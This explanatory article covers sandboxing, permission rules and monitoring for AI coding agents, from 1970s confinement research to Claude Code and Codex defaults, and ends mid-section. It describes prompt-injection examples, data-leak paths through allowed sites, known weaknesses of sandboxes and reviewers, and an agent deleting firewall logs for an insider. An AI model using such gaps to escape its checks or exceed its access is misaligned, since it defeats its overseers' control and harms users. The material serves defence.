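# Sandboxing and monitoring of AI agents, and why early developers neglected them

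## Where containment, permission scoping and monitoring came from

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over several steps. The tools can be almost anything a program can call, such as a web search, a file editor, a command line or a mailbox. An agent often works with its user's own access to files and accounts, and nobody can predict exactly what it will do. Security researchers have dealt with such programs since the early 1970s. They advise confining them, giving them only the access they need, and recording and checking what they do. Developers nevertheless released many of the first agents, from 2023 on, without these protections or with a setting that turned them off. Some hosted products, however, ran in isolated environments from the start.

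### A coding agent at work

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The ordinary program around the model, called the harness, sends the model the request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request for a single action, in this case running the test. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the list of messages, which the model processes again before requesting the next step. The model next requests two source files. The code needs a library that the machine lacks, so the model requests a command to install it, then a change to one line, and then another run of the test. The loop ends when the model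 signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its limit on steps.

The model has only produced text, and the harness has carried out every action on the computer. In a plain setup, the harness runs commands with all the developer's permissions, so it can delete the home folder as easily as it can run a test. Installing the package is itself risky, because the command downloads code that strangers wrote and may run some of it immediately.

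An agent can do harm by mistake, such as by deleting the wrong folder or overwriting a day's work. It can also do harm through prompt injection, in which text the agent reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. For example, a software package's documentation might contain a line telling any AI assistant to send the developer's passwords to a certain web address. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) give a travel example in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*. A user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool adds a note to its results telling the agent to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker.

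Zhang and colleagues see an old weakness here. Computers keep code and data in the same memory, and many attacks on software and websites work by getting a machine to treat data as code. Language models make the two even harder to separate, because the text they read can steer what they do. Developers also cannot simply block all instructions from outside. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent learns to use a tool from the tool's documentation, which is also outside text that changes the agent's behaviour.

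Containment means limiting what an agent can affect, whatever it tries to do. This is usually done with a sandbox, an isolated environment in which something outside the model enforces limits on files, network and processes. A container is a light sandbox, an isolated set of processes that shares the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, which separates it more strongly from the host. Outbound network control restricts which addresses a sandboxed program may contact. The agent in the example could work in a sandbox that holds a copy of the project and can reach only the site that distributes packages.

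Permission scoping means deciding which files, tools, accounts and network addresses an agent may use, and for how long. It overlaps with containment, but the two differ once the agent holds valid credentials. Even the best sandbox does not protect a company's code repository if the agent inside has a key that permits deleting it. Developers can set some permissions in advance and leave others to an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow an action before it runs. In auto-approve mode, the agent acts without asking.

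Monitoring addresses the remaining question of what the agent did. A monitor is a program or person that reviews an agent's actions or written reasoning and can raise an alert or stop the agent. A log provides no protection until someone or something examines it.

### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) described the containment problem in much the same form it takes with AI agents. A customer runs a service, which is a program someone else wrote, and gives it private data to work on. Lampson thought designers already knew well enough how to keep the service from accessing anything else. The remaining problem was that the service could send its owner the data the customer had given it. Such a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a service that does its job badly leaves wrong outputs as evidence.

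Lampson listed ways a service can leak data. It can write to a file in its owner's directory, send a message to another process, or encode information in the bill for its services. It can open and close files in a pattern that a second program reads one bit at a time by checking whether each file is locked. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, which a program running alongside can detect from changes in performance. Lampson called a path like this last one a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information.

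Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would close every path for leaks. Lampson rejected this rule as "quite impractical," since even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. In the workable version, the program may call others if each is either trusted or also confined, and if the confined program's own caller controls what goes into the remaining channels. He also described a less demanding option, in which the customer tolerates some leakage but limits its rate. Coding agents present the same choice, because the network connection an agent needs to fetch a package also gives it a way to send data out.

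Writers on advanced AI discussed confinement well before 2023. In 2012 Roman Yampolskiy borrowed Lampson's term for a paper on the "artificial intelligence confinement problem", and that year Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed how to box in an "oracle" AI that only answers questions. They were concerned with systems far more capable than the people confining them, which might persuade someone to let them out.

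### A check on every access

Permission scoping needs something to enforce it, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) supplied the standard design. The report was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a user with a legitimate account who writes a hostile program. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user's programs may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted actions in the cells.

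The panel required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The commercial systems of the day did not meet these requirements. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system suspended its memory check for most of its own operations, including those it carried out on behalf of a user's program. It also had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify.

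Anderson blamed the designers, who "never considered other than a benign environment." They expected accidents and built controls to contain them. Deliberate attack seemed unrealistic to them in the commercial world, where most of their customers were. Anderson also wrote that security has little chance of success when it is added to a finished system. The report's account of the designers' thinking is a panel's judgement of other people's motives. Similar claims about agent developers need to be checked against what those developers wrote and shipped.

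### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) drew eight design principles from this kind of experience. Tests on many general-purpose systems had all shown that users could write programs to get information they weren't authorized to have. No one knew how to build a large system without flaws, so the principles were meant only to make flaws fewer and less serious. Four of them bear most directly on agents.

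**Least privilege** is the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. A hotel key card works this way, since it opens one room and stops working at checkout. The rule limits the damage from mistakes, though it doesn't prevent them. It also makes the source of the damage easier to find, because fewer programs could have misused the access in question. For the agent with the failing test, least privilege would mean permission to change one project and no access to the developer's mail.

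**Fail-safe defaults** means that access requires explicit permission, so anything nobody has thought about stays blocked. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency. Saltzer and Schroeder favored this approach because its errors are easier to notice. A mistake in a list of permitted actions blocks someone, who notices quickly, while a gap in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, which nobody may ever notice in normal use. A blocklist of dangerous commands is therefore a weaker way to restrict an agent, since any command its author forgot will run.

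**Complete mediation** requires a check on every access to every object. A bank card comes close if the bank checks each purchase, so that a card reported stolen at noon is declined a few minutes later. Inspecting a concert ticket once at the gate does not meet the requirement. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed. A "don't ask again" button on an approval prompt stores this kind of result.

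**Psychological acceptability** means that protection must be easy enough for people to apply it routinely and correctly. For example, staff may prop open a heavy fire door with a chair because they pass through it all day. Zhang and colleagues, who restate the 1975 principles for agents, expect people to leave burdensome mechanisms unused or switch them off. Saltzer and Schroeder also pointed out that users make errors when they have to translate their own idea of what needs protecting into a very different specification language.

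The remaining four principles are to keep the design simple, to avoid relying on its secrecy, to require two keys instead of one where feasible, and to share as little machinery between users as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded all eight as warnings, not absolute rules, and the principles can conflict. If complete mediation means asking a person to approve each access, that person soon loses patience.

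### Audit trails and intrusion detection

Saltzer and Schroeder had less faith in records of break-ins. They compared such records to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet, where a thief can get in but the damage will show. They thought computers offered no such assurance, because a clever attacker can undo the traces.

In *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance*, Anderson (1980) argued that better access controls would increase the need for audit trails. Audit trails would be virtually the only way to detect actions that are "authorized but excessive", as when a clerk who may read any customer's file copies all of them. Anderson's client already collected detailed logs along with its accounting data. But most of its weekly or monthly audit reports went to data-processing staff, and the people responsible for the data generally received none.

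The method was to establish each user's normal hours, session lengths, file use and data volume, and look for departures from them. Anderson expected an intruder on someone else's account to show up as extra use, perhaps at odd times. Employees who misused their own access would be harder to spot, and no statistical test would catch one who extracted two records too many or printed Snoopy calendars. An intruder who controlled the operating system could switch off the recording, so Anderson proposed keeping independent records at several points, all of which the intruder would have to subvert. For the same reason, a log that an AI agent can edit is poor evidence of what the agent did.

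Dorothy Denning turned the approach into a general model. According to the textbook chapter *A Historical Perspective*, her 1986 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (the journal version followed in 1987) is widely considered the founding work of the field. By then the research institute SRI was building a prototype, IDES, with US Navy money. IDES was, according to the chapter, the first system to combine statistical techniques with fixed rules.

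Some of this literature was hard to find. Both Anderson reports came out of contract work and circulated mainly among colleagues. Matt Bishop of the University of California at Davis helped to collect such reports on a CD-ROM for the IEEE's security committee (TCSP). In the committee's *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*, he complained that developers overlook the early work and waste time rediscovering its problems and solutions.

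### From chroot to small virtual machines

Virtual machines were available from the beginning. Anderson's 1972 report mentions IBM's CP-67 and VM/370, which gave each user a simulated computer with an operating system of the user's choice. Saltzer and Schroeder explain the underlying mechanism. A hardware register holds the start and length of the memory range a program may use. Extra circuitry checks every memory reference against that range, and only a supervisor program can change the register.

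In 1979, Unix gained a simpler form of containment, the chroot call, which makes a process treat one folder as the whole file system. The process can still use the network, however, and can escape the folder if it has administrator rights. FreeBSD's jails added limits on processes and network addresses in 2000.

Web browsers made sandboxing routine because nearly every page runs code that the visitor has never seen. In the layers of protection Christodorescu and colleagues describe, one policy determines which outside scripts a page may load, another restricts the data those scripts can read, and frames isolate third-party content. From 2008, Google's Chrome also used separate processes with few rights to display pages. Almost none of these protections requires a decision from the user.

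Containers grew out of Linux features that give a group of processes its own view of files, network and other processes, and Docker made them convenient to use from 2013. Since containers share the host's kernel, a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. Amazon's Firecracker, released in 2018, made stronger separation more practical by starting small virtual machines, each with its own kernel, in a fraction of a second. Today's agent sandboxes draw on the same tools. Developers in 2023 therefore had the technology to confine a program, but they still had to adapt it to programs that need the user's real files and accounts.

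### How people respond to permission requests

Approval prompts rely on a person to do the checking, and by 2023 research on smartphones had shown that this can fail. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported two studies of the screen that Android then displayed before installing an app. The screen listed everything the app would be able to use, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel.

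The first study was an internet survey of 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps. For the second, researchers interviewed 25 San Francisco Bay Area users in a coffee shop. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and hid their interest in security to avoid putting participants on their guard. Each participant had to find and install a coupon app on their own phone while describing what they were doing. Once the participant had passed the permission screen, the interviewer asked what had been on it.

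In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. Direct observation during the interviews produced nearly the same figure. Of 24 participants, 4 looked at the permissions screen, 10 knew about it but did not look, and 10 did not know that it listed permissions. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three of their multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed, and even those who said they had looked at permissions averaged just 30%. Android's wording added to the confusion. It put the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 27 respondents thought it allowed charges to their credit card, almost as many as the 30 who picked phone calls.

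Felt and colleagues thought the warnings could still be of some use. A fifth of the interviewees could describe in detail a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation, and the researchers suggested that these people might warn others through user reviews.

The study covers a screen that appears once for each app, so it offers little direct evidence about prompts that repeatedly interrupt the same piece of work, and only hints about fatigue. Three of the ten participants who knew about the screen but skipped it volunteered that they had stopped looking at it. About 90% of apps displayed such warnings, and one participant had gradually stopped worrying about the location permission because so many apps requested it.

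Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) warned in *Android Permissions Remystified* that people who face security decisions too often, and in harmless situations, may become habituated and approve every later request without regard for the consequences. Their own data concern how apps use their permissions. They modified Android to record when apps reached protected data, collected 27 million data points from 36 people, and interviewed the participants at the end. At least 80% would have preferred to block at least one request, so people who click through a warning may still object to what it permits.

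## How a software agent is confined, authorised and watched

The coding agent in the earlier example needed a missing library, so the model requested a command to install it. Written rules, an approval prompt, an operating system boundary and a network control can each check or block that request before it changes anything on the computer. A log can record what happened, and a monitor may review the action before or after it runs. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents, offer all of these controls but differ in which ones they enable by default.

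### One tool call from request to effect

Suppose a developer runs Anthropic's Claude Code with its sandbox on and in Manual mode, where a person approves most actions. The harness checks the requested command against the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A command that joins several smaller ones can run without a prompt only if every part is permitted.

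The harness performs this check without involving the model. A developer instruction such as "never install packages" influences what the model requests, but only a deny rule makes the harness refuse the request.

In this case no rule applies, so the harness shows the developer an approval prompt with the exact command. The developer can approve it once, approve it and save a rule for similar commands in the same project, or refuse. The developer sees only the command, which includes the library's name but no information about the scripts it will run during installation.

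After approval, the harness starts the command inside the sandbox, and the operating system applies the limits to the command and every process it starts. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can by default write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. If an install script tries to change a file elsewhere in the developer's home folder, the operating system blocks the change, even if the command looked harmless in the prompt. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the boundary belongs in the operating system because a harness can inspect a tool call before it runs but can't monitor or control what the resulting process does next.

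The command also has to download the library, but it has no direct network access from inside the sandbox. It must go through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each requested site against a list of allowed sites. The list starts empty, so the first connection to the package site triggers a second prompt.

The command's output then goes back to the model. A monitor can examine the call before it runs, in time to prevent harm, or review the log later, with the results as evidence.

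### What Claude Code and Codex switch on by default

The table compares Claude Code and Codex sessions on the user's own machine. It is based on their makers' documentation, from October and November 2026 for Claude Code and June 2026 for Codex.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Network access inside the sandbox | No sites allowed at first; a new site needs approval | Off; a command that needs the network requires approval |
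| Who reviews actions at the start | A second model, in terminal and VS Code editor sessions | The user, when an action would cross the sandbox's limits |
| Setting that removes most or all checks | "Bypass permissions" mode | "Full access" with approvals off |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings in Codex. The sandbox mode determines what commands can technically do, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. The usual combination lets the agent read files, edit the project and run commands there without asking, but the agent must ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. Codex recommends a read-only mode in a folder without version control, where the user could not easily undo a change.

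Claude Code now normally starts in auto mode, a form of auto-approve mode in which a second model checks many actions before they run. The check does not restrict what an approved command can do once it is running, and Anthropic says auto mode does not guarantee safety. A user who accepts the defaults therefore has a reviewer but no operating-system boundary. Codex does run commands inside such a boundary by default, and the user approves exceptions to it.

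UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of slides for computer science students, lists "the sandbox is on by default" as a common misunderstanding. The instructor also shows the settings on their own laptop, which allow every shell command except about twenty disastrous ones. The instructor explains that the real protection in this setup comes from habits, such as saving all work to a remote copy and reviewing changes, and advises students not to start with these settings.

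Both companies also offer hosted versions, which run in isolation from the start. Codex's cloud version uses containers that OpenAI manages, and Claude Code's uses virtual machines that Anthropic manages.

### Process restrictions, containers and virtual machines

A sandbox can take several forms, which differ mainly in how much of the host computer remains within reach.

| Option | What it separates | What it still shares with the host | Set-up | Speed |
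|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions on a process | Selected files and network addresses, for one process and everything it starts | The kernel, installed programs, and often read access to the user's files | Built into macOS; two extra packages on Linux | Close to normal |
| Container | A group of processes with its own files and network | The kernel, plus any folders and credentials the user passes in | A system image with the project's tools, a choice of shared folders, and firewall rules | Close to normal |
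| Virtual machine | A complete operating system with its own kernel | The hardware and the software that divides it up, plus any shared folders | A full system image and reserved memory, or a hosted service | Slower to start and heavier on memory |

Claude Code and Codex both use process restrictions for their local sandboxes, through Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. These restrictions are convenient because the agent can work on the real project with the developer's own tools. But set-up can fail on recent versions of Ubuntu Linux, which block a feature that bubblewrap needs until an administrator adds an exception. Claude Code's sandbox does not run on native Windows, though it works in the Linux environment that Windows provides. Codex has a separate Windows sandbox.

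NVIDIA's security testers prefer virtual machines because Seatbelt, bubblewrap and ordinary containers all leave the host's kernel exposed to the code inside, and coding agents routinely run new code. gVisor places a second, simplified kernel between the program and the host's. NVIDIA rates it above a fully shared kernel but possibly below a virtual machine.

The vendors describe how much sandboxing slows an agent but give no measurements. NVIDIA calls the overhead of virtualisation modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. In 2025, Anthropic described the overhead of its process sandbox as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower. Both claims are plausible for an agent that waits several seconds for each reply, but the slowdown may be noticeable in a project that compiles thousands of files.

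A sandbox's protection also depends on which parts of the agent run inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's file editor and web tools run outside it but are subject to permission rules. Hooks (scripts the harness runs at set moments) and local MCP servers (helper programs that give an agent extra tools) also run outside it, with the user's full access. Anthropic therefore tells users who turn off permission prompts to run all of Claude Code, including these helpers, inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate wrapper that applies the process restrictions to the whole program.

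Putting the whole agent inside the sandbox also has a drawback, because its login details often go in with it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can send out anything the container holds, including Codex's own credentials. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to keep users or workloads in separate environments if they must not share data. Even with a local sandbox, the harness sends the prompts and the files the agent reads to the company that runs the model.

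### Why file limits and network limits need each other

By default, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands read nearly the entire computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. If the sandbox restricted only which files a command could change and left the network open, a command could leak those secrets over a single outgoing connection.

If the sandbox restricts the network but lets commands write anywhere, a command could alter a file that other programs run automatically, such as the start-up file of the user's command line. The altered instructions would later run outside the sandbox with full network access. The file and network limits therefore protect each other, and Anthropic advises users who loosen one to check that they have not also undone the other.

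NVIDIA applies the same reasoning in its mandatory controls, which limit network connections, block writing outside the project, and block changes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are. The last control is needed because some configuration files are inside the project, where the agent can otherwise write freely. Claude Code's sandbox protects its settings there, and Codex makes its own settings folder and the project's version-control data read-only. NVIDIA recommends limits on reading but doesn't require them, perhaps because builds and tests often depend on files outside the project.

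Even with both kinds of limit, data may still leak through any allowed site. This is an instance of Lampson's confinement problem, since a site that supplies code may also accept uploads. Anthropic gives github.com as an example of a domain so broad that allowing it can let data leak. Its proxy allows or blocks traffic based on the site name that the program supplies and by default does not inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't tell whether the program is downloading code or uploading stolen data.

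Codex's cloud version reduces the problem by splitting the work into two phases. During set-up, the environment can use the network and any passwords the user has configured, and it installs the software the project needs. OpenAI then removes the passwords and starts the agent, which works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. This suits projects whose libraries are known in advance. The agent with the failing test, which discovered a missing library halfway through, would have to stop or get network access.

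### Rules, credentials and secrets

Allow, ask and deny rules are the simplest form of permission scoping. In Claude Code, a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule, so a ban on every command for Amazon's cloud service also blocks the harmless one that lists files, even if another rule allows it. This is inconvenient, but it prevents an overlooked allow rule from defeating the ban. OpenAI's Codex has similar rules for commands that run outside its sandbox, which users can allow, forbid or subject to a prompt according to the words the commands begin with. Users can also stop Codex from reading particular files, such as those that hold local secrets.

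OpenAI (2026) describes the rules for its own staff's use of Codex. Codex may look at proposed code changes on GitHub without approval, and it may inspect the company's computing clusters for debugging. The company can block specific dangerous commands or require approval for them. Administrators set some of these requirements centrally, and users can't override them.

Rules about commands match text, so a slightly different command can often run the same program. In an example from UT Austin's slides, a rule forbids the agent's file-reading tool from opening the folder with the user's keys, but a shell command can still print a file from that folder. Anthropic says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program." It helps prevent accidents, but a firm limit has to come from the sandbox.

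Limits that a user states in conversation are weaker still. If a user writes "don't push" during a session in auto mode, the reviewing model treats this as a reason to block any attempt to publish the code. But the model finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and the harness sometimes shortens long conversations. If the shortened version omits the instruction, the limit no longer applies.

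Vendors disagree about whether an agent should remember approvals. Claude Code can save an approval as a permanent rule for the project, and Codex lets users approve a type of action for the rest of a session. NVIDIA argues against storing approvals for actions that break the sandbox's limits, because an approval given for a legitimate action may later let an attacker's action through. Its position is closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, but it requires more prompts.

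An agent's credentials also need to be limited in scope. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), produced with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives a hypothetical example. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. These actions look normal in the log because the agent has permission to perform them. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to act on their behalf.

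The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, issuing credentials that expire when the job ends, and checking permission on every request. A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use it, but does little against misuse during the job, when the risk depends mainly on what the credential permits.

A better arrangement keeps the credential out of the sandbox. Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of a real password. When the command sends a request to an approved site, the proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real password, so the command can log in without ever holding it. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the substitution, and users must name each credential themselves because Claude Code has no built-in list of secrets to hide.

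Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the hosted version of Claude Code protects the user's GitHub credential. A proxy outside the sandbox holds the real credential, and the sandbox contains only a limited substitute. When the agent tries to upload code, the proxy checks the substitute and the content of the request, such as whether the upload goes to the agreed branch. It attaches the real credential only if these checks pass. The agent can still upload bad code to that branch, but it can't use the user's account for anything else.

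### Logs and monitors

The usual security records show that a process started or a file changed, but a useful log of an agent's work also shows what the user asked for. Codex can record the user's request, the result of each tool call, whether a person or a setting approved the call, and which network connections the proxy allowed or refused. OpenAI leaves the export of these records off by default, partly to keep local sessions self-contained, and hides the text of requests unless the organisation chooses to store it. These defaults protect privacy, but a team that never turns on export will have no central record to consult after an accident.

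The agent should also be unable to alter the log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents in environments where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it. In their example, an insider asks a maintenance agent with broad write access to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

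The simplest monitors apply fixed rules to these records. A rule might raise an alert when an agent changes its own privileges or contacts an unfamiliar site. Other monitors learn what is normal for an agent and flag departures from it, much as Anderson proposed for human users in 1980. Both methods are predictable and need little computing power, but they work poorly on actions whose meaning depends on the task, such as deleting a folder, which the user may have requested.

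A second language model can review an agent's actions, taking the user's request into account. In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness allows read-only actions and most edits to the project without review, and applies the user's rules to some other actions. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewing model. By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outside addresses, deleting files that existed before the session, or disabling a test that guards a security feature. If the sandbox is also on, the agent's model must list the sites a command needs. The reviewer considers the list together with the command, and if it approves, that command alone can access those sites.

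To guard against prompt injection, the harness removes the results of earlier tool calls before it sends actions for review, so hostile text in a web page or file can't reach the reviewer directly. The reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions. But removing the results also removes some useful information. If the agent asks to delete a folder whose name appears only in an earlier result, for instance, the reviewer can't tell what the command would delete, and blocks it.

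Codex's optional reviewer has a narrower job, examining only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as an attempt to leave the sandbox or reach a blocked site. Actions within the sandbox go ahead without review. The reviewer rates the risk of each request. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk requests, refuses critical ones, and can approve high-risk ones only with sufficient evidence that the user authorised the action. In both products, an action generally does not run if the review itself fails.

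Monitors also differ in what they are authorised to stop. Claude Code's reviewer can block a single action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, as may happen in an unattended run, the harness still refuses the blocked action but lets the agent continue with other things. A person or another program must decide whether to end the run.

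At OpenAI, a separate security program raises an alert when Codex does something unusual on an employee's computer. An AI system then reads the Codex logs, compares the action with the original request, and passes its analysis to the company's security staff, who decide whether the action was expected, a mistake or something serious. This review starts after the suspicious event, so it can limit the consequences, but the sandbox and the approval rules must prevent the first harmful step.

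### The arithmetic of false alarms

Harmful actions are rare, so most of a monitor's alerts can be false even when the monitor is accurate. Suppose an organisation's agents carry out 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

- True alerts: 90% of 10 = 9
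- False alerts: 0.1% of 999,990 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. A person who spends five minutes on each of the 1,009 alerts needs about 84 hours, or two working weeks, to review them all, and would still miss the one harmful action that triggered no alert.

Reducing false alarms raises the share of alerts that are real far more than catching more of the harmful actions does. A monitor that caught all ten harmful actions would still produce only 10 true alerts among 1,010. If it caught nine but wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless actions, there would be about 100 false alerts to 9 true ones, or one real alert in twelve. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could raise only about nine false alerts in a million actions.

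A sandbox can improve the figures by reducing the number of actions that need review. Suppose only 10,000 of the million actions would cross its boundary, and all 10 harmful ones are among them. If the same monitor reviews only those 10,000, it gives 9 true alerts and about 10 false ones. Codex's reviewer works on this principle. The approach assumes that harmful actions always cross the boundary, but an agent can write a security flaw into the project's own code without leaving the sandbox.

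The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens next. A thousand reports for a person to read are a serious burden. If the monitor instead blocks the action and gives the agent a reason, one unnecessary refusal in a thousand actions may do little harm, because the agent can often try another way. But false alarms tend to cluster. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean its reviewer lacks information about the user's systems, so one team may get many unnecessary refusals while another gets almost none.

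### Where sandboxes are weak

Some weaknesses come from a wrong setting. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, perhaps because a package is missing, the harness by default runs commands without it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would require the harness to refuse to run them, and administrators can configure it to do so. By default, the agent may also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, and a rule that allows the command also allows the rerun. In Codex, turning on network access without the network filter gives commands unrestricted internet access. These options exist for practical reasons, usually because some tool does not work inside the sandbox.

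Shared services can also undermine the boundary. Many computers run background services, such as a database or the service that manages containers, that accept requests from other programs. These services run outside the sandbox with their own permissions, so a sandboxed command that can contact one may be able to use it to do things the sandbox forbids. Anthropic warns that access to the container service effectively gives access to the host.

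In other cases a trusted program outside the sandbox acts on files that the agent has written. Code editors, version-control tools and the agent's own hooks read files from the project, and some run what they find there. Even if the sandbox worked perfectly while the agent was active, the harm may come later, when one of these programs opens the folder. Protecting configuration files reduces the danger, but the protection can be incomplete. On Linux, Anthropic's wrapper for the whole agent makes its list of protected files at launch, so it does not cover files the agent creates later. Anthropic advises users to review those files after an unattended run.

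A sandbox used for months becomes riskier because it collects old passwords, code and downloads. NVIDIA recommends destroying and rebuilding sandboxes regularly, or using a new one for each task.

### What official guidance asks for

Government agencies began to address agents specifically in 2025. That August the US standards agency NIST proposed "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. According to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), the proposal covered single-agent and multi-agent systems, chatbots, predictive systems and the development of AI software. NIST presents the overlays as a practical guide to protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information.

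On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced a more detailed guide written with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies. The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. They also recommend isolating the agent, monitoring its internal steps as well as its results, and requiring human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

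The agencies want organisations to manage agents with existing security methods rather than treat them as a separate field, and much of the guide applies principles from the 1970s to new software. But they acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that the available tests are so sensitive to small changes in wording and circumstances that reliable checks of an agent's security are nearly impossible. Until this improves, they advise organisations to put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency. Limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive work is strict compared with the usual use of coding agents, which often handle a company's private source code.

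That month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the co-authors, told organisations more bluntly that an agent is not ready for deployment if they cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had taken unsanctioned or unintended actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* summarises the advice, which is that organisations should not rely only on safeguards within the model or the harness. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends a robust sandbox that blocks network connections by default where possible, along with short-lived credentials and a named person responsible for the agent's work. It also wants organisations to be able to halt an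 agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. The harness then receives no further tool calls, but a command already running may continue until someone stops it too.

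## Why security principles were hard to apply to language-model agents

The official guidance of 2025 and 2026 treats agents as new software that needs old protections. Researchers who have tried to apply those protections to agents report difficulties, so early developers may have left controls out because the controls did not fit. Some of these difficulties explain a missing permission rule much better than a missing sandbox.

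### Tasks that nobody knows in advance

Someone has to know a program's task to give it only the access that task requires. This is feasible on an Android phone because an app does a fixed set of things. Its developer picks permissions from a list, and an outsider can examine the code to see whether a torch app needs the address book. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agents lack everything this procedure depends on. An agent has no fixed program to examine, because the model in effect writes a new one for each request, and no app developer knows what the request will be. Only the user knows, and the user may have no security training.

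Their example is a browser agent asked to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that page and write in its comment box, with no other access to GitLab or to the user's browser session. Nobody could have written this rule before the request arrived. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires only reading. The harness could clear the agent's context and derive a new rule from the new request alone, which is safe but discards what the agent has learned. If it keeps the context, hostile text from the web page may influence the new rule. A careful rule can also turn out too narrow, because the issue may depend on a second one that the agent ought to read.

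Security rules are also hard to write for browser agents, which act through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks is nearly meaningless, since one click may open a page and the next may delete a project. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a research sandbox, ceLLMate, that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, where the effect of an action is easier to recognise.

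In practice, they write, an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them. They quote OpenAI's advice to enable only the connectors (links to outside services) that the task needs, which leaves the user to apply least privilege by hand.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) offers a partial answer. A planning model lists the steps before the agent reads any outside material, and the harness then gives the agent only the tool each step needs. If the plan is to calculate a total and email it, the email tool is unavailable during the calculation, so hostile text can't make the agent send a message at that point. This works less well when the plan has to change. The coding agent that discovered a missing library midway would need a new plan, and the outside text it had already read could influence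 that plan.

Developers therefore cannot set exact permissions when they do not know an agent's tasks in advance, but coarse limits require far less foresight. Hardly any coding request involves the user's photographs or the passwords for an unrelated project, so a developer can block access to those without predicting specific tasks.

### An agent with its user's keys

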